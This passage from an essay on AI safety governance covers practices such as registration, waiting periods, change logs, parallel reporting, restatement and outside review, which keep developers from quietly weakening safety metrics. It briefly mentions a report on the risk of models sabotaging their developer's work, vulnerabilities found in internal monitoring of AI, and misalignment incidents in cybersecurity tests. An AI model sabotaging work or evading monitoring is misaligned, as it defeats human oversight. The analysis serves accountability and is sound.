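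No large AI developer appears to register its dangerous-capability tests routinely, but some AI researchers register their studies. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a pre-registered test of AI agents, used a fixed decision rule with three possible verdicts. The researchers put the rule in a public code repository before the main runs. They also logged three amendments to their registered plans, so readers can judge the timing of each one. The first two preceded all the runs they affected. They made the third after finding faults in the protocol, so it preceded only the repeat run.

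A developer can evade registration by registering a vague plan or by running the test privately first. The date of registration also needs checking. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics evaluate AI, lists its deviations from a plan that the researchers registered before they posted the paper, but this doesn't show that the plan came before the data. Dates in a code repository can be set by hand, so a third party's record is stronger evidence. As the STREAM criterion is worded, a developer could earn full credit by stating that it had registered nothing.

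The paperwork takes little effort, but as the medical trials showed, someone also has to spend time comparing the plan with the result. Publishing details of weapons tests could help attackers, so a developer can file the sensitive parts with a government institute instead.

### Waiting before a weaker rule takes effect

Greenblatt's criticism of Anthropic's 2025 security change implies that a company should not substantially weaken a policy just before applying it. He meant this as a default, which a company could override with a satisfactory explanation. A waiting period would turn this norm into a rule. After the developer published a weaker policy, the old one would still apply for a fixed time, such as 30 days.

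If changes had to wait 30 days to take effect, the security standard that Anthropic narrowed on 14 May 2025 would have stayed in force until 13 June. The company could have released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May under the old standard or held it back for about three weeks. Outsiders would have had time to object, and Anthropic would have had to show whether it met the old standard.

A waiting period for changes protects any element in the published text and is especially useful for thresholds and deadlines. None of the developers or laws covered so far appears to impose one. The nearest equivalent is the EU code's two-week rule for a developer's first framework.

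A developer could avoid the waiting period by calling a weaker rule a clarification, or by keeping the text and interpreting it narrowly, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. It could also announce the change early, when it foresaw a problem but didn't yet have a result. That would still be an improvement, because critics would have time to respond. The main drawback of a waiting period is that a bad rule stays in force a little longer. An exception for urgent corrections would reduce this problem but give developers a reason to describe their changes as urgent.

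McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to report how long their safety teams had to interpret results before release. They note that teams had only hours or days before some past releases. Such a team has little time to argue against a proposed rule change, so a waiting period would help staff as well as outside critics.

### Separating the metric's owner from the team that needs the pass

One practice is to separate the people who define a metric and approve changes to it from those responsible for meeting the target. This mainly protects the measurement method and the rule for deciding whether the target was met, where small judgements can determine the result.

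Four Anthropic employees wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work. Two other employees and METR reviewed the report separately, and Anthropic published both reviews with it. Anthropic also showed both sets of reviewers the redacted passages and asked whether the redactions were appropriate, which made it harder for the writers to hide an awkward fact by calling it sensitive (Anthropic, 2025).

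Separation between two teams inside a company is easy to weaken because they usually report to the same executives. JPMorgan's own model reviewers missed the spreadsheet errors that halved its reported risk. Separation also requires more staff and slows decisions.

A developer can also reduce the pressure on its judges by making less depend on their verdict. Before it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the automated-research threshold. The company said it did not want its compliance to rest on "difficult and subjective assessments". Staff then had less to gain from finding that a model fell just short of the threshold. The drawback was that some models might not have needed a report.

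### Dated change logs with marked-up text

A good change log gives the date of each change, the reason, the approver, and the old and new wording with the differences marked. It shows changes to any of the six elements written into the policy, but not to tests that a company has moved out of the policy, as Anthropic did in 2024.

Anthropic logs changes to its policy and roadmap and archives earlier goals, and OpenAI logged the changes to Astra's alignment tests. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic went further by putting a section on policy changes between the executive summary and the detailed risk assessments. The section covers the two rewritten capability thresholds, the dates that risk reports cover, redactions and the governance of reviews. Anyone who reads past the summary therefore learns of the rule changes before reaching the full argument for each verdict.

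The usual weakness of a change log is that its entries contain too little detail. A company can describe a looser deadline as a clarification, or leave out the late result that prompted the change. A required field for "last result known before this change" would make that result harder to leave out. Keeping a log takes almost no effort, so developers have little excuse for not having one.

### Parallel reporting

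For a period after changing a metric, the developer applies both the old and new versions to the same system and publishes both results. This is the most direct protection against redefinition of the metric's object, scope, method or threshold, because it shows whether the change reversed a verdict.

Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic's August assessment, its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The possible uplift comes close to the first half of the old test, which asked whether a model could "significantly help" such people. Whether the models would have crossed the old threshold depends on how destructive the resulting weapons could be, so a short verdict under the old wording would have been valuable.

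AI developers and evaluators have used parallel reporting only occasionally. METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI published Astra's results on its updated alignment tests in an appendix. The STREAM standard would make a similar practice routine. It asks for results under different safeguards, tools or other major conditions, partly to discourage cherry-picking. In its hypothetical example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, more resources and the best of five answers counted.

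Small changes to a familiar test need the same treatment. McCaslin and colleagues cite ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark that OpenAI converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model. OpenAI said it wanted a harder and more realistic test, which is a good reason, but the benchmark's name stayed the same. A reader who compared o3's score with an older multiple-choice score would underestimate o3.

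A developer can evade the practice by ending the overlap too soon or putting less effort into the old test. A sensible minimum is to run both tests until the new metric has produced at least one result that nobody had seen when they chose it. This takes extra computing and staff time, which can be substantial for tests that need human experts. When the old test has leaked into training data, its results may mean very little despite the extra work.

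### Restatement, and the February 2026 risk rating

A restatement recalculates earlier results after the method changes or an error is found. It mainly guards against redefinition of scope and method, by keeping results comparable over time.

The clearest example from an AI developer is in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company's biological-weapons filters had not run on its contractor platforms. The Next Web reports that a setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so finding those exchanges later required going back to the raw transcripts. By the time the gap closed in April 2026, about 50,000 people had generated around 133 million exchanges.

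Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the human users had written in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

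Anthropic revised its February rating of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low" and rated the current risk "low but not negligible", according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). The revision shows readers that the February rating was wrong. Without it, they would have seen a rise from "very low" to "low" and might have attributed it to newer models.

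The same report raised the rating for misalignment, the risk of models causing harm on their own, from "very low" to "low". This was a new rating for a new period. Anthropic attributed the increase to incidents in cybersecurity tests and said its arguments probably still supported the old label. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes this change from the chemical and biological one, which it calls "quiet". That description seems fair, since Mowshowitz reports that the chemical and biological change appears in section 4.6.1 of a 186-page document.

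The restatement is credible because it made Anthropic look worse, and the company also warned that it now thought similar gaps were more likely. But outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, whereas JPMorgan restated an amount in dollars. The scale also has too few steps to show how much Anthropic reduced the risk by closing the gap in April.

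A developer can avoid restatements by not looking for old errors. Searching is expensive and may force the developer to publish something embarrassing. Critics who treat every restatement as a scandal strengthen the incentive not to look.

### Outside review and embedded evaluators

In an outside review, people who do not work for the developer examine its evidence and publish a judgement. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough. A compliance review can protect all six elements only if the reviewer also judges compliance against the framework's previous text.

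Anthropic and the Emirati developer G42 have committed to commissioning compliance reviews. The best evidence that outsiders find things insiders miss comes from METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It advised readers to use the original, which assessed the report as METR had received it. This kept the criticism on record even if Anthropic corrected the report.

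Embedded evaluators work inside the company for longer and see more than ordinary reviewers do. They could notice a change to a metric while staff were still discussing it and see which alternatives staff had rejected. By October 2026, Anthropic had committed to hosting such evaluators and planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them, covering their funding, access and independence. METR's 11-week examination of the company's internal data is a partial precedent. Mowshowitz also reports that a METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, although none was as severe as those the company already knew about.

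The developer can still limit what reviewers see, redact what they write or choose reviewers it expects to be lenient. An evaluator who needs continued access may also soften a conclusion without being asked. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* treats independence as essential because better methods cannot remove a conflict of interest. Reviews also take up expert time, and each person with deep access adds to the security risk. An annual audit of the kind Illinois will require takes less expert time and adds less risk than permanent access, but it may not examine a change until months after the release it affected.

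Anthropic has also had its model Mythos 5 check the misalignment section of the August report for misrepresentations and omissions. The model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and the review took only 24 minutes. Besides the criticisms described earlier, the review disclosed that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the risk level. Under the STREAM standard, developers should report disagreements of this kind. But a company's own model is not an independent reviewer, and the review noted this conflict of interest at the start.

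### Public trackers

Trackers save copies of published policies and compare versions to find changes. The Midas Project's Watchtower does this for AI companies' policies, and METR maintains a list of framework versions. Open Terms Archive automates a similar process for the terms governing the use of generative AI products. Since November 2025, it has checked 56 documents from 12 services twice a day.

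Trackers protect the same elements as a change log, even when the company keeps no log. They are cheap to run, and the company cannot switch them off, but they record only public text. A tracker would have recorded the new wording of Anthropic's security standard in May 2025, but not whether the company met the old wording. It would have recorded nothing when OpenAI interpreted its misalignment clause narrowly, because the clause did not change. The Midas Project found that case by reading the model's system card, which required some knowledge of the framework.

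### Changing a bad metric by an agreed procedure

One objection to most of these practices is that they lock in bad metrics. AI tests become outdated quickly, and a developer that cannot replace one will report numbers it no longer believes. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even when doing so seems foolish, but he partly accepts this objection. He argues that if a company could never relax a rule, it could never risk making a strict one.

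All of these practices allow later changes. McCaslin and colleagues let developers change an interpretation after registering it, provided they acknowledge the change. A developer can also agree on a procedure for changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a developed version of this approach for medical devices that use AI.

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a device. Since a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan has three parts:

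- a description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make;
- a protocol for developing and testing each change, including the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will manage the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test cases. The ordinary rules still apply to any change outside the plan.

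A safety framework could include a similar plan for its metrics. For example, it could require testers to replace a hacking benchmark with one built from newer vulnerabilities once any model scores above 95%. They would run both versions on the last two models, and an outside body would approve the new threshold before anyone tested the next model. With such a plan in place, OpenAI's replacement of ExploitBench after Astra scored 100% would have followed an existing rule.

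The analogy is imperfect because the FDA lets a manufacturer change the product while the standard for judging it stays fixed, whereas AI developers would be allowed to change the standard. Their plan would therefore need stricter limits, such as a rule that no pre-agreed change can reverse the verdict on a model already tested. AI developers also have no regulator that approves such plans, and a company could write one broad enough to permit almost anything. The clause on "overly conservative" tests in Anthropic's first policy was a forerunner of such plans, but it required no outside approval. Nobody can list in advance every way a test may fail, so some changes would still need case-by-case review.

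### A change record for the monitoring target

The developer that raised its monitoring coverage from 70% to 93.3% by excluding "low-risk" workloads could have documented the change in one table. The dates, names and March figures here are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric and target | Share of internal AI workloads under monitoring; at least 90% by 30 June 2027 |
| Element changed | Scope |
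| Change to the text | After "all internal AI workloads", adds "except those classified as low-risk" |
| Last result known before the change | 70%, on 10 June |
| Approved and in force | 20 June |
| Result under the old rule | 700 of 1,000, or 70%: missed |
| Result under the new rule | 700 of 750, or 93.3%: met |
| Workloads removed | 250, none of them monitored |
| Reason | These workloads cannot edit code or reach sensitive data |
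| Estimated risk of each | One-fifth that of an ordinary workload, which gives risk-weighted coverage of 87.5% |
| March result | 66.7% under the old rule; 88.9% under the new |
| Requested by | Head of AI deployment, who was responsible for meeting the target |
| Approved by | Chief technology officer |

The March row is based on an assumed 900 workloads, of which 600 were monitored and 225 would later have counted as low-risk. If the company compared its published March figure with its new June figure, coverage would appear to rise by nearly 27 percentage points. Applying either rule to both months gives a rise of 3 to 4.5 points.

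Few companies would volunteer a record this complete. The next table shows how much of it each practice would reveal if used alone, and what evidence supports the practice.

| Practice | What outsiders would learn | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Advance registration | The target originally covered all workloads | Long use in medicine, with uncertain effects; rare in AI safety testing |
| 30-day wait | The old rule still applied on 30 June, so the company missed the target | Only proposed |
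| Separate metric owner | Possibly nothing, but the request might have failed | Some use in AI; failed at JPMorgan |
| Marked-up change log | The exemption arrived ten days before the deadline | In use; has let critics identify weaker rules |
| Parallel reporting | 70% and 93.3% describe the same workloads | Occasional use in AI; JPMorgan shows the harm of omitting it |
| Restatement | Most of the apparent gain since March came from the new rule | One clear AI case |
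| Outside review or audit | Whether the excluded workloads really are low-risk | Has found errors in AI developers' evidence |
| Embedded evaluator | Whether staff discussed the deadline when they proposed the exemption | Promised, with a partial precedent |
| Public tracker | The wording changed, even if the company kept no log | In use; has supported complaints, but no known penalty |
| Pre-agreed change plan | Whether the company had provided for such an exemption before it fell behind | In use for medical devices; untried for AI safety metrics |

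An audit of the exemption can be small. To stay at 90% or above, the company can count at most 777 workloads, so no more than 27 of the 250 exclusions can be mistakes. If 28 were mistakes, an auditor who checked 30 of the excluded workloads at random would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. Finding one mistake would be a good reason to check the other 220 workloads, though it would not prove that the company had missed its target.
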